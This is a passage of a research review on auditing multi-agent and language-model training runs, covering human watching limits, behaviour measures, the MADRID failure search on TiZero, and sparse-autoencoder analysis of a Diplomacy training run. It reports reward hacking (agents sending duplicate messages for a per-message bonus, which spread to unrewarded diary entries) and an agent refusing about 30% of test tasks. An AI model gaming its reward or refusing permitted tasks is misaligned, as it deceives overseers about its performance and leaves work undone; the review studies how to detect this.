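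These limits probably understate what an auditor can manage, because the participants had to steer the robots as well as watch them. *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) concluded that navigation is the bottleneck and that people should continue to identify targets. *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Lewis and Chien, 2010) reports that, in earlier experiments, people monitoring 12 robots found twice as many victims when they did not have to navigate.

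People who mainly watch robots overlook a great deal. In an experiment by Wang, Lewis and Chien, 30 pairs of people each shared 24 simulated robots for 25 minutes to search for victims. Half of the pairs set the robots' routes, and the other half had robots that found their own way. Pairs with self-navigating robots found more victims, an average of 15.9 compared with 12.3, but they also missed more. A victim appeared on a robot's camera without anyone marking it about 70 times per session, compared with 43 times for the pairs who set the routes. The self-navigating robots moved almost constantly and covered more ground, so their cameras showed more than two people could take in.

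A recording removes some of this pressure, because an auditor can pause and replay it. The auditor then misses fewer events but spends more hours reviewing them.

A much larger number comes from a military field exercise in November 2021. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. Two people took turns as commander, wearing a virtual-reality headset to direct a swarm of ground robots and drones through an urban training site. Only 3.2% of the researchers' 12,181 estimates of the commanders' workload indicated overload.

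The commanders managed this by ordering groups to carry out tactics such as surveying a building, rather than following a hundred robots individually. Software chose suitable robots and planned their routes. The display grouped robots that shared a tactic, and the commander could hide whole classes of objects. This is a good way to run a mission, but it hides details an auditor may need. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that operators often still need to see individual robots to diagnose faults.

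Hunt and colleagues also tested people who only watched the drones, without steering them. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through, and the viewer had to name its colour. Changing the number of drones by two or four between clips had no clear effect on accuracy. When the number jumped by eight or more, viewers did worse than when it stayed the same. Hunt and colleagues do not give a maximum number of drones, and they cite earlier researchers who considered a universal limit impractical because so much depends on the task and the display.

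The participants in these experiments knew what they were looking for, and none had to find an unknown fault in learned behaviour. In the maze and rescue studies, the robots also worked largely independently. Wang, Lewis and Chien cite a finding that coordinating two robots to push a box together takes up all of an operator's attention. Agents that learn together are often more like the box-pushing pair than a dozen robots searching separately, so the limits from these studies may be too high for them.

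### What people still catch

The sampling formula also supports watching, because it depends on the size of the sample but not the size of the collection. Ten random recordings have a 97% chance of including at least one example of a habit that appears in 30% of runs, whether there are a thousand recordings or a billion. Watching a small random sample is therefore likely to reveal frequent faults that are visible in a single run, however many runs there are.

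Faults of this kind do occur in large collections. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Wynne and Ududec of the UK's AI Security Institute used software to examine 6,390 records of AI agents taking tests. One model had used the tool for submitting answers to refuse roughly 30% of its tasks. The researchers found this automatically, but anyone who read ten of that model's records would very probably have seen a refusal too.

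People also notice things that no measure was built to catch. During the Diplomacy training, agents earned a small reward for each message they sent in certain phases of the game, and they learned to send duplicates. The researchers' software detected this ordinary reward hacking. While investigating the duplicates by hand, Yan and colleagues were surprised to find that the agents had also begun to write duplicate diary entries. The diary earned no reward, so someone designing a check for unearned points would have had no reason to include it. A keyword search later confirmed the pattern across the records.

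The researchers had already used software to locate the duplicate messages, so they did not discover them by reading at random. Still, the case shows how little time the human part can take. Reading ten Diplomacy records takes about 25 hours and gives a 95% chance of encountering any habit present in at least 26% of the runs, including one that nobody had thought to measure, if the reader recognises it.

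## Warehouse and football teams: behaviour measures and automated search for failures

Finding faults that are rare or look like ordinary play requires methods that cover far more episodes than a person can watch. For agents that do not use language, researchers have computed behaviour statistics, similar to the object counts in hide-and-seek, and written programs that search for situations in which a trained team plays badly.

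### Three measures of behaviour

Khlifi and colleagues track three measures alongside the team's reward. Policy entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the actions available. If π(a|o) is the probability that the agent takes action a after observation o, then

H(π) = −Σ π(a|o) log π(a|o)

where the sum runs over all actions. A robot that picks among six actions at random has an entropy of log 6, or about 1.79 with natural logarithms. If it takes one action 95% of the time and each of the other five 1% of the time, its entropy is about 0.28. A high value means that the agent is still trying many things, and a low value means that it has settled on a few. It may have settled on something bad. A robot that carries one crate in and out of the loading bay all day could have the same low entropy as one that delivers crates by a well-practised route.

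Agent update divergence measures how much training has changed a policy between an old version π′ and the current version π:

D(π‖π′) = Σ π(a|o) log [π(a|o) / π′(a|o)]

Suppose a robot used to take the left and right aisles equally often. If it now takes the left one 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37, and if 51% of the time, 0.0002. Khlifi and colleagues interpret a persistently high value as a sign that the agent is still exploring varied strategies, and a low one as a sign that it is becoming predictable. The measure doesn't quite support this, because a robot that keeps choosing at random with the same probabilities has a divergence of zero, so the divergence needs to be read together with the entropy.

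Task switching measures which actions an agent actually takes when the researchers evaluate it. They count how often it took each action, then turn the counts n into proportions with a function called softmax:

T(a) = exp(n(a)) / Σ exp(n(b))

where the sum runs over all actions b. A high value means that the agent relies heavily on that action. The name is slightly misleading, because the counts ignore order. A robot that alternates between two actions gets the same result as one that finishes with the first before starting the second. Taken literally, the formula also exaggerates differences. If a robot takes one action 60 times and another 40 times, the ratio between their values is e²⁰, or about 485 million to one, so the robot appears never to take the second action. Plain percentages would be easier to interpret.

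### Explaining why one training method beats another

Khlifi and colleagues tested five training methods on seven foraging tasks and three warehouse tasks, with ten training runs for each. In the foraging game, each agent and food item has a level, and agents can collect an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. In the warehouse, robots bring requested shelves to a goal and then return them, but they earn a reward only for the delivery.

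One of the methods, MAA2C, almost always beat another, MAPPO, at foraging. The reward curves showed the gap but not the reason for it. In one task, the MAA2C agents' policies changed slowly at first and then a lot, while the agents became more certain of their choices. The MAPPO agents got stuck early, remained so for more than a million steps, and relied heavily on one movement action. Khlifi and colleagues suspect that MAPPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy, may have trapped the agents in a mediocre strategy. This is plausible, but the measurements come from a single training run, and the researchers report no experiment that varied the limit.

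In the warehouse, three methods based on Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, barely learned. Earlier researchers had blamed the rare rewards. The task-switching measure suggested another explanation, because the successful teams relied on a single action and the failing teams did not. Q-learning trains on a stored collection of past experience, and Khlifi and colleagues propose that this collection contained too few examples of the action in the right situations. They point out that such examples would be hard to find by hand. An engineer could test their explanation by adding examples to the collection. Until someone does, relying on that action could equally well be a result of successful learning rather than its cause.

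The measures also take more computation as the number of agents grows, and the task-switching measure does not suit continuous actions, such as steering angles, because an agent may never repeat one exactly.

### When the reward looks the same

Researchers were already using policy entropy to check multi-agent training before deep networks became common. In *Why Global Performance is a Poor Metric for Verifying Convergence*, Abdallah (2009) simulated 100 agents in a ten-by-ten grid. Tasks arrived at the 16 agents in the middle. Each agent could carry out a task or pass it to a neighbour, and the aim was to finish tasks quickly.

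With a training method called GIGA-WoLF, the average time per task levelled off after about 75,000 steps, as if the agents had finished learning, but their average entropy was still falling at 200,000 steps. Abdallah therefore extended the run to 600,000 steps and found that performance began to worsen after 250,000. Well before that decline, the falling entropy showed that the agents were still changing, but not whether the change would be harmful, because entropy also falls when agents learn successfully.

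*Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports that rewards can level off without the agents playing well. The paper tested the size of the training gradients as an alternative measure, but this did not clearly show whether learning had settled.

Entropy describes one agent at a time. To compare agents with each other, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, propose a measure known as SND. It takes every pair of agents, gives both the same observation, and measures how far apart their responses are. The result is the average over all pairs and a sample of observations:

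SND = average of W(πᵢ(o), πⱼ(o)) over all pairs i, j and observations o

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one agent's distribution of actions into the other's. The divergence described above would be a poor substitute. Suppose two robots steer with average settings of 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The divergence between them is 50. If the standard deviations fall to 0.01, the divergence rises to 5,000, although the average settings are still just as far apart. The Wasserstein distance is 1 in both cases.

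SND is an average over all pairs of agents, so it doesn't show which agents differ from each other. If four players in a team of five behave identically and the goalkeeper is at distance 1 from each of them, four of the ten pairs differ and SND is 0.4. A team in which every pair is 0.4 apart gets the same score. An auditor therefore also needs the distance for each pair.

Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used SND in an experiment where the reward did not show a skill the agents had learned. Two linked agents, one larger than the other, had to pass through two gaps to reach a goal. At first both gaps were wide, and the agents learned to behave alike. After 100 rounds of training, the researchers narrowed one gap so that the larger agent no longer fitted, and the success rate fell to about half. The agents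 gradually learned to send the larger one through the wider gap. When the researchers widened the narrow gap again, the reward returned to its original level, but SND stayed high.

So the pair had earned the same reward on the same task at two different times, with different behaviour. This difference helped the agents cope immediately when the researchers narrowed the gap again. A comparison pair that had to share one policy had also recovered its reward after the gap widened, but it failed again when the gap narrowed.

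Bettini and colleagues also trained five-player football teams against hand-written opponents. In one group, all players shared a policy, while in another, training held the team's SND at 0.2. The best team from each group scored in almost every match. When these two teams played each other 10,000 times, the diverse team had more possession and won 50.6% of the matches, though the rest could include goalless matches as well as losses. In diverse teams, one player learned to stay back and keep goal, which players with a shared policy could not do. SND did not reveal this difference because the researchers had fixed its value in advance. But the distances between individual players showed that the goalkeeper behaved differently from the others, and the matches between the two teams showed that their equal rewards had been misleading.

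### How MADRID searches for bad play

Behaviour measures summarise the situations that agents happen to meet. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) presents MADRID, a program that instead searches for situations in which a trained team does badly.

A low score alone would be a poor guide, because any team will concede a goal from a hopeless position. MADRID therefore uses regret, which is the difference between what the best possible policy would score in a situation and what the trained team scores. Since nobody has the best possible policy for a complex game, MADRID substitutes a reference policy:

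estimated regret = reference policy's average score − trained team's average score

If the reference would score 0.7 and the team scores 0.2, the estimated regret is 0.5. If the best possible policy would score 0.9, the true regret is 0.7. With exact averages, the estimate is never higher than the true regret, because no reference can beat the best possible policy.

In football, a situation is a set of starting positions for the ball and 20 outfield players. The search works as follows:

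1. The program fills an archive with random situations. The archive divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is, and each cell holds one situation for each reference policy.
2. It picks a stored situation and moves the players and the ball by small random amounts.
3. It plays the altered situation several times with the reference policy against the trained team, and several times with the trained team against a copy of itself. The difference between the average results is the regret.
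4. It finds the cell for the new ball position. If the cell is empty or holds a situation with lower regret, the new situation takes its place. Otherwise the program discards it.
5. It returns to step 2.

Suppose a cell near the halfway line holds a situation with a regret of 0.25. The program moves a defender slightly, and the regret rises to 0.5, so it keeps the change. If the change had also moved the ball into a neighbouring cell that already held a situation with a regret of 0.75, the program would have discarded it.

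The archive uses a method called MAP-Elites. Each cell keeps its own worst case, so the search cannot fill the archive with many versions of one failure near the penalty spot. Making small changes to situations also lets the search build on those that already cause some trouble. An alternative is to train an opponent specifically to beat the system. Samvelyan and colleagues cite earlier researchers who did this to KataGo, a leading Go program. Their opponents won more than 97% of games against it, although amateurs could easily beat them. MADRID does not train a new opponent and needs no access to the trained network's internals.

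### What the search found in TiZero

Samvelyan and colleagues tested MADRID on TiZero, a system that had learned 11-a-side simulated football in 45 days of large-scale training. Ten learned agents, each with 19 possible actions, control the outfield players, and the game's own software controls the goalkeeper. The reference policies were 48 copies of TiZero saved during its training and three simple programs that come with the game.

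Each trial ended at the first goal or after 128 steps, compared with 3,000 steps in a full match. A policy scored +1 for a goal, −1 if its opponent scored, and 0 if nobody did. The researchers averaged scores over four trials, and regret could range from −2 to 2. One situation reached 1.75, which could happen if the reference scored in all four trials while TiZero, playing against a copy of itself, conceded in three and drew the fourth: 1 − (−0.75) = 1.75.

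In random situations, average regret was slightly below zero, meaning TiZero played a little better than the references. After 5,000 rounds of search, a nominally weaker reference outperformed TiZero in about 90% of the situations in the archive and scored against it in about 70% of trials. The program had selected these situations because TiZero did badly in them, so the figures don't estimate how often it fails in a normal match. A comparison version of the search, which kept an archive but drew new random situations instead of altering stored ones, did about as well at first and then fell behind.

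The researchers then watched the worst situations and described 11 kinds of failure:

| Part of play | What TiZero did wrong |
|---|---|
| Attack | Passed to players who were offside |
| | Shot from narrow angles |
| | Kept the ball when a teammate was better placed |
| | Shot while sprinting, which made shots easier to block |
| | Hesitated before shooting |
| | Ignored balls it could have reached and scored from |
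| Defence | Failed to tackle opponents who moved slowly with the ball |
| | Left attackers a clear path to the goal |
| General movement | Shot into its own goal |
| | Ran back and forth without purpose |
| | Moved the whole team back to defend while the ball was near the other goal |

Samvelyan and colleagues don't give a count for each kind of failure, but they report that hesitation was the most common when the reference was one of the game's simple programs. Two of the failures seem to result from TiZero's players sprinting all the time. A count of their actions would have revealed the constant sprinting, but a designer might have taken it for energetic play, whereas the search found situations in which it worsened the team's score.

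People still had to watch recordings and name what they saw, but the program chose which ones to show them. Each run took about eight and a half days on one graphics processor, so three runs for each of the 51 reference policies come to roughly 1,300 processor-days, not counting the comparison methods.

### What the search can miss

MADRID can find only failures that a reference policy avoids. If every reference shoots from narrow angles, a narrow shot produces no regret. This is a concern with TiZero because 48 of the 51 references are earlier versions of it and probably share many of its habits. The other three, which are simple programs, helped because they pass to well-placed teammates when TiZero often does not.

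The choice of features also affects what the archive keeps. Suppose two arrangements of players have the ball in the same cell, and one leads to an own goal with a regret of 1.5 while the other leads to hesitation with a regret of 0.6. For any one reference, the archive keeps only the first. Also sorting by the distance to the nearest defender would separate the two, but the designer would have to think of that feature, and every extra feature multiplies the number of cells to fill.

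Regret depends on a score, which is a more serious limitation for finding training bugs. In the earlier warehouse example, one pair earned 180 points by carrying a crate in and out of the bay, while a pair working as intended earned 20. With the second pair as the reference, the regret is 20 − 180 = −160, and the search would rate the trick as excellent play. If the score instead counts distinct crates delivered, the regret is 20 − 2 = 18, and the fault is obvious. The search can therefore expose a reward hack only if its score differs from the reward that the agents learned to exploit.

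On the other hand, MADRID could find a failure to learn that looks normal on video. The robots that ignored heavy crates earned 2 points each when 4 were possible. Comparing them with a reference pair that lifted heavy crates together would give a regret of 2, but someone would first have to train or write that pair.

The search can also overestimate regret by chance. Suppose that the reference and TiZero are equally good in some situation, where each scores in half of its trials and neither side scores in the rest. With four trials each, there is a 1 in 256 chance that the reference scores in all of its trials and TiZero in none. Among 5,000 such situations, about 20 would compete for a cell with a measured regret of 1 when the true value is zero. An auditor should therefore replay the archived situations before trusting their scores.

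Even a real failure may not matter much. The program places players at random and then shifts them, so it can create arrangements that would never arise in a match. An own goal from such an arrangement shows that TiZero is fragile, but someone still has to judge whether a similar one could occur in use.

### Tracing a failure to its source

When a team fails, an engineer will want to know which agent went wrong first. In a closely connected team, this may not be the first agent to visibly fail. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding the agent where the failure began.

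The method slightly disturbs what each agent observes and checks how sharply the agent's policy reacts. It flags any agent that becomes much more sensitive than it was in fault-free runs. It then uses the critic, a network that estimates how good the agents' combined actions are, to work out which teammates could have pushed the flagged agent into this state. It follows the strongest influence back from agent to agent until it finds no stronger source. In one example with five agents, the researchers disturbed agent 3 from step 5 onwards. The method flagged agent 1 first, at step 7, and traced the fault back to agent 3.

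Across two simulated environments and two training methods, the program identified the right agent in 88.2% to 99.4% of episodes. Most of this accuracy came from the initial alarm. The researchers report that when the alarm pointed to the wrong agent, the trace corrected it in 40.1% to 76.9% of cases, with the lowest rate for a team of five.

Shefin and colleagues also compared their measure with reward. They disturbed an agent both when the critic indicated a strong influence on a teammate and when it indicated a weak one. In a three-agent navigation task, the strong-influence moments led to longer instability in 77.7% of the pairs compared. They led to a greater loss of reward in 48.4%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Shefin and colleagues take this as evidence that reward hides weaknesses, but it could also mean that some of the instability did the team no harm. In a StarCraft combat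 task with the same training method, the figure for instability was only 54.5%.

The researchers started each failure in these tests by forcing one agent to take bad actions. A learned fault may instead involve the whole team from the start, and there may be no fault-free runs to compare it with. The method assumes each failure has a single source, so it is better suited to a robot that suddenly malfunctions than to ten robots that have all learned to avoid the same aisle.

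### Reading the networks directly

To explain why a group behaves as it does, researchers can also test its policy in situations that did not occur. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) do this with a virtual agent that the real agents cannot see. They place it at every point in the arena, feed what it would observe there into the trained network, and colour each point according to the network's output. The resulting map shows what an agent would do anywhere in the arena at that moment.

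They applied this to simulated prey that lost a point when a predator touched them and paid small penalties for using energy. Nothing rewarded staying together, yet the prey formed herds. The map showed that they were heading for the lines where the two nearest predators are equally far away, since moving off such a line brings a prey closer to one of them. This suggests that the prey were responding to the predators' positions, though someone watching the herd might have guessed that they had learned to follow one another. The method works well when behaviour depends on location, but a person has to recognise the pattern on the map, and a simulated electricity market has no obvious equivalent of an arena to map.

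Poupart and colleagues use the term "direct interpretability" for reading trained networks. They argue that agents built from simple, readable parts often perform worse and can fail to capture behaviour that emerges between agents, and that extracting a simpler copy after training takes a lot of computation and scales poorly. Their proposals include comparing which parts of an observation each agent relies on, grouping agents whose networks represent situations similarly, and training linear probes at intervals to see when a capability appears or disappears. Most of this was a research agenda when they published it in 2025, and they found few existing studies of multi-agent networks to build on.

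*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) extracts logical rules that people can read from agents' policies, and uses measures based on these rules to follow training with one or several agents. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead reads a single small agent's internal activity directly. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that split this activity into separate features, to recover the agent's strategy in a rule-learning game.

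*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) is closer to the multi-agent case. It trains linear probes on driving policies in traffic, looking for both the car's own plan and its predictions about surrounding vehicles. This could help an auditor decide what to repair. A car that cuts in because it mispredicted another car's movement needs better predictions, but if the prediction was correct, the problem is in its plan or its reward. A successful probe shows only that the network contains the prediction. To test whether the prediction affects the driving, a researcher would have to change it inside the network and see whether the car drives differently.

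## Diplomacy: language models and feature detectors read a training run

Measures such as policy entropy suit agents that choose from a short list of actions. A language model's action can be a paragraph of negotiation, and it may never write the same paragraph twice, so counting actions reveals little. Yan and colleagues tried two other ways to find what changed while a language model learned to play the board game Diplomacy. In one, language models summarised the games. In the other, a program tagged every piece of text with the concepts it contained and looked for tags that became more or less common. Both methods produce hypotheses, such as "the agent issues more ultimatums as training goes on". The researchers then tested whether these hypotheses were useful to experts, other language models and volunteers.

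### The game and its rewards

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for supply centres, the territories that support armies and fleets. They negotiate between moves and may break any promise. The trained model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, played France. It could write text and call tools, including ones to send a message, submit orders, write in a diary or end a phase. Each game lasted ten phases, with up to 40 turns per phase.

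| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gaining or losing a supply centre | +1 or −1 |
| Each centre above the starting number | +0.2 |
| A message during a movement phase | +0.02 |
| A message during a retreat or adjustment phase | −0.05 |
| A malformed tool call | −0.1 |

The training method, called GRPO, compares games with one another. The model plays a group of 16 games under the same conditions, and each game gets an advantage:

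advantage = return of this game − average return of the group

If the average is 4 and one game returns 5, its advantage is +1, and training makes everything the agent wrote in that game a little more likely. A game that returns 3 has the opposite effect.

Small bonuses can matter under this rule. Suppose two games end with the same territory, but the agent sent 50 more messages in one of them. That game's return is higher by 50 × 0.02 = 1, which equals the basic reward for capturing a supply centre.

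The researchers did two training runs of 25 steps each, with eight groups of games per step, or 3,200 games per run. The score improved in only one of them. For most of the analysis, they used a sample of 900 games from that run, about 28% of its games.

### Summaries of summaries

The summarising method has three stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash turns each record of about 50,000 tokens into a timeline of about 10,000 tokens, with messages and diary entries quoted word for word.
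2. The same model condenses 36 timelines from one training step into a single summary of about 10,000 tokens. Its instructions ask for common patterns, new behaviour, and differences between the best and worst games.
3. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the 50 step summaries, 25 from each run, and proposes hypotheses about how behaviour changes over training.

Summarising each step separately keeps the order of events, which the last model needs to describe a trend. Each quotation is labelled with the game it comes from, so a person can look it up and check that a claim is not invented.

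Summarizing loses a great deal of detail. The 36 records from one step contain about 1.8 million tokens, and their summary contains 10,000, a reduction by a factor of 180. The summary may well omit a habit that appears in only one of the 36 games. Altogether, about 90 million tokens of play led to 14 hypotheses.

### A feature detector borrowed from another model

A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts the list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. The nonzero entries, called features, often match a concept that a person can name.

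If x is the original list, the SAE computes the features z and then tries to rebuild x from them:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The squared term is small when the rebuilt list x̂ is close to the original. The sum penalises active features, so the SAE learns to describe each token with only a few of them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In an invented example, the word "Majesty" in a message activates a feature for royal titles at 8.2 and one for polite address at 3.1, with almost all the others at zero. Nobody chooses the concepts in advance, so someone has to look at the text that activates a feature to find out what it represents.

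Yan and colleagues used a ready-made SAE with about 262,000 features from Gemma Scope 2, a collection built for Google's Gemma 3 models. They fed the records of Qwen's games to Gemma and used the SAE to tag Gemma's internal activity. Because Gemma only read the records, the features describe how Gemma represents the text, not what happened inside Qwen. If Qwen planned a betrayal without writing anything about it, this method would miss the plan.

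In return, the method works on any agent whose records are available, even if its internals are not. It also makes different stages of training comparable, because with a single SAE a feature has the same meaning at step 1 and step 25. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* that separately trained SAEs number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 in one is unrelated to feature 500 in another.

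*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had already used SAE features as tags for comparing chatbots, and found, for example, that Grok-4 anticipated users' needs more often than another model did. Diplomacy records are much longer than a chatbot's answer, so the program processes them in pieces:

1. It cuts each record into spans of 1,024 tokens, with a new span starting every 512 tokens.
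2. It runs each span through Gemma and stores up to 100 of the strongest features for each token, which makes about six billion values.
3. It keeps only the values for text that the agent itself wrote.
4. For each feature, it reduces a whole game to one number: whether the feature appears at all, or its maximum, mean or sum.
5. It calculates how closely that number follows the training step.

For the last step, the researchers used two kinds of correlation. One, Spearman's, compares ranks instead of sizes. If a feature's totals at five successive training steps are 2, 3, 7, 9 and 40, their Spearman correlation with the step number is 1, because each total is higher than the one before.

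The design limits what the program can find. A span is about 2% of a record, so no feature can connect a promise in one phase with an attack three phases later. Keeping only the agent's own text removes the other six players' replies, so the program also misses any pattern that appears only when both sides of a conversation are read together.

Some of the 262,000 features will correlate with the training step by chance. Even if none had any real connection with training, a threshold that lets through one in a thousand would still pass about 262 of them. About 60% of the features in the study correlated positively with training, possibly because the agent wrote more as training went on, which would raise the total of almost every feature. A strong correlation is therefore only a reason to examine a feature more closely.

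### Naming and grouping the features

A person can't inspect thousands of features, so a language model does this too. In automated feature labelling, known as autointerp, the model reads passages that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. It also rates the feature from 1 to 5 for how interesting it is and how consistent the passages are. The instructions give possessive pronouns in alliance proposals as an example of the top rating for interest, and apostrophes as an example of the lowest.

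Even correctly labelled features were often of little use alone, so Yan and colleagues added a step they call Meta-Autointerp. They discarded features rated below 3 for interest and asked a language model to group the rest into meta-features, each with a concrete description and a direction (more or less common with training).

One meta-feature combines four features, including references to Napoleon, aristocratic titles and words for empire. In a game about European powers, a slight increase in words like "empire" would be weak evidence of a persona, but together the four features show that the model playing France had adopted an imperial one. Two of the features rose sharply at step 13. The researchers confirmed the rise by counting keywords and by measuring how close the agent's messages were in meaning to the feature labels.

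Grouping features by description can put together features that have similar labels but respond to different passages. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a later program that first tests each hypothesis, then groups hypotheses that separate the same examples in the same way, whatever their wording.

### What the two methods found

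The summaries covered strategy and competence: alliances against Germany, more aggressive diplomacy, and fewer tool-use errors, whereas the features captured habits of language, such as the Napoleonic persona, ultimatums, formal alliance proposals, and sentences in which the agent stops to correct its own reasoning. The features also suggested that the agent switched into foreign languages more often and produced more garbled text as training progressed.

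Garbled text and stray languages are side effects that a reward curve doesn't show. The training setup may have made them more likely, because Yan and colleagues left out the penalty that many training methods apply when a model drifts from its original way of writing.

Two of the lead researchers work at Gutenberg, a company that now offers the SAE method as a developer tool and so has a commercial interest in it. Gutenberg reports that the method finds hypotheses that complement those from language-model judges, which agrees with the Diplomacy results. No independent team seems to have repeated the study.

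### Duplicate entries that earned nothing

One feature captured the duplicate messages described earlier, and another captured the duplicate diary entries. The two rose and fell closely together, although only the messages earned a reward.

In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Yan and colleagues describe this as a new pattern in which a rewarded behaviour generalises to similar actions that earn no reward. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that GRPO applies one advantage to everything the agent wrote in a game. If games with many duplicate messages scored above average and happened to contain some duplicate diary entries, training would have strengthened both, even if the agent had not generalised. A general drift towards repetitive text would produce the same correlation.

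Retraining without the message bonus could help to separate these explanations. The diary duplicates should disappear if either of the first two is right and persist if the cause is a general drift. The researchers acknowledge that they left causes largely untested.

### The run that never learned to end a phase

The two training runs had similar rewards until step 9, when the successful one pulled ahead. Yan and colleagues asked whether SAE features could have revealed the difference sooner. At each step, they trained a logistic regression classifier on 20 features to tell which run a game came from.

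They scored the classifier by its AUC, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random game from the successful run than to a random game from the other run. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was at least 0.8 from step 6 onward and close to 1 after step 9.

A single feature, which responded to correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game, accounted for most of this. In the successful run it changed sharply from step 6, as the agent learned to use the tool, while in the failed run it stayed flat. An engineer can act on this diagnosis, perhaps by changing the instructions for the tool. Knowing what to repair would be worth more than the money saved by stopping the failed run at step 6 instead of step 9, which would be about $1,800 if the total cost of $30,000 was spread evenly over both runs.

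The result is much weaker as evidence for an early warning system. The researchers knew which run had failed when they trained the classifier. During live training, the classifier would have shown at step 6 that the runs had begun to differ, but not which one would fail. Two runs that both went on to succeed could differ just as clearly if their agents adopted different styles. The researchers tested the classifier on games left out of its training, but those games came from the same two runs. Measuring how often such a divergence predicts failure would require more runs.

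A simpler measure might also have worked. The agent had ten tools, and a program can count how often it calls each one. A curve of calls to the tool that ends a phase would probably have shown the same split, and it is a natural thing for someone who builds such an environment to plot. The advantage of the features is that nobody has to think of this count beforehand.

Research on mathematics problems gives another reason to compare SAE classifiers with simple measures. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes an SAE trained on high- and low-reward answers. Its features mostly tracked whether the answer was complete, although they had seemed to separate good reasoning from bad. A classifier using only word frequencies reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.83.

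The failed run also shows why missing actions are hard to notice, since a call the agent never made leaves no text to summarise. *Insights Generator* (2026) includes a method for finding them. A language-model agent reads a sample of 50 to 200 records and predicts the text another agent would have produced if it had taken the expected step. It then searches for such text and compares groups of records to see where that text is missing.

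### Three tests of the hypotheses

Hypotheses about training are easy to produce and can sound convincing without being true. Yan and colleagues tested theirs with three groups, and the results conflict:

| Source of hypotheses | Experts: helpful | Experts: clear | Language-model judges: significant gain | Volunteers: more accurate with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 (21%) | 1 of 6 |
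| Meta-features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 (90%) | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 (45%) | Not tested |

The experts were three developers who had built and debugged the Diplomacy environment. They saw 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them, and answered yes or no to whether each was worth exploring and whether they could apply it clearly to new examples. They rated summaries slightly above meta-features, but the difference is too small to mean much. Three people rating 14 hypotheses give 42 answers to each question, so a score of 0.90 corresponds to 38 yes answers, and two fewer would lower it to about 0.86.

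In the other two tests, a judge or volunteer had to say which of two short excerpts came later in training, with and without the hypothesis as a hint. Most of the summary hypotheses failed by this standard, although experts had found them the most helpful.

The short excerpts explain part of the conflict. One summary hypothesis was that France is eliminated less often in the first years of the game, and another was that the agent proposes peace just before it attacks. Verifying either takes a much longer stretch of play than a 250-token excerpt. The test suits hypotheses about wording, which is what the features capture, so it is a poor basis for deciding which method finds more true hypotheses.

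There are better ways to test several of the summary hypotheses than asking someone to guess from a fragment. For example, a program could count how many games at each step end in early elimination, or how many orders are invalid.

### How the judges' test favoured the features

The judges were the language models Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. To decide whether a hint helped, the researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the answers that the hint changed. If a hint turns 20 wrong answers into right ones and 5 right answers into wrong ones, the test calculates the probability that 25 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly. That probability is about 0.004, so the gain counts as significant under the usual limit of 0.05.

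Some hints raised accuracy substantially, by 53 percentage points for self-correction and 46.8 for the Napoleonic persona. But the choice of excerpts made the task easier. For a behaviour that supposedly increases during training, the researchers picked a late excerpt in which the feature was active and an early excerpt at random.

A false hypothesis could pass this test. Suppose the agent mentions Napoleon in a steady 2% of passages throughout training. The researchers chose the late excerpt because it mentions him, while the random early one has a 98% chance of leaving him out. A judge who reads the hint "mentions of Napoleon increase" would therefore pick the right excerpt almost every time. The test shows that a judge can recognise the behaviour from its description, but the evidence for the trend has to come from the correlation with training step.

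Yan and colleagues also tried a fairer version in which they drew both excerpts at random. The average gain for features fell only from 8 points to 7, and the gain for summaries stayed at 8.3. This is some evidence that the trends are real. The gap between the two methods also looks much smaller in these results than 90% against 21%.

Sample sizes may explain part of that gap. Fifty pairs and three judges should give 150 answers per hypothesis, but one summary hypothesis has a gain of 12.5%, which isn't a whole number of answers out of 150. The judges must therefore have answered a different number of questions about it. If they saw fewer pairs for the summary hypotheses, a real gain would have been harder to distinguish from luck.

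Without a hint, the three judges barely agreed (a kappa of 0.04, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). With a hint, kappa rose to 0.61. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that the hypotheses contain a real signal, but agreement would probably have risen somewhat anyway, because all three judges had received the same instruction about what to look for.

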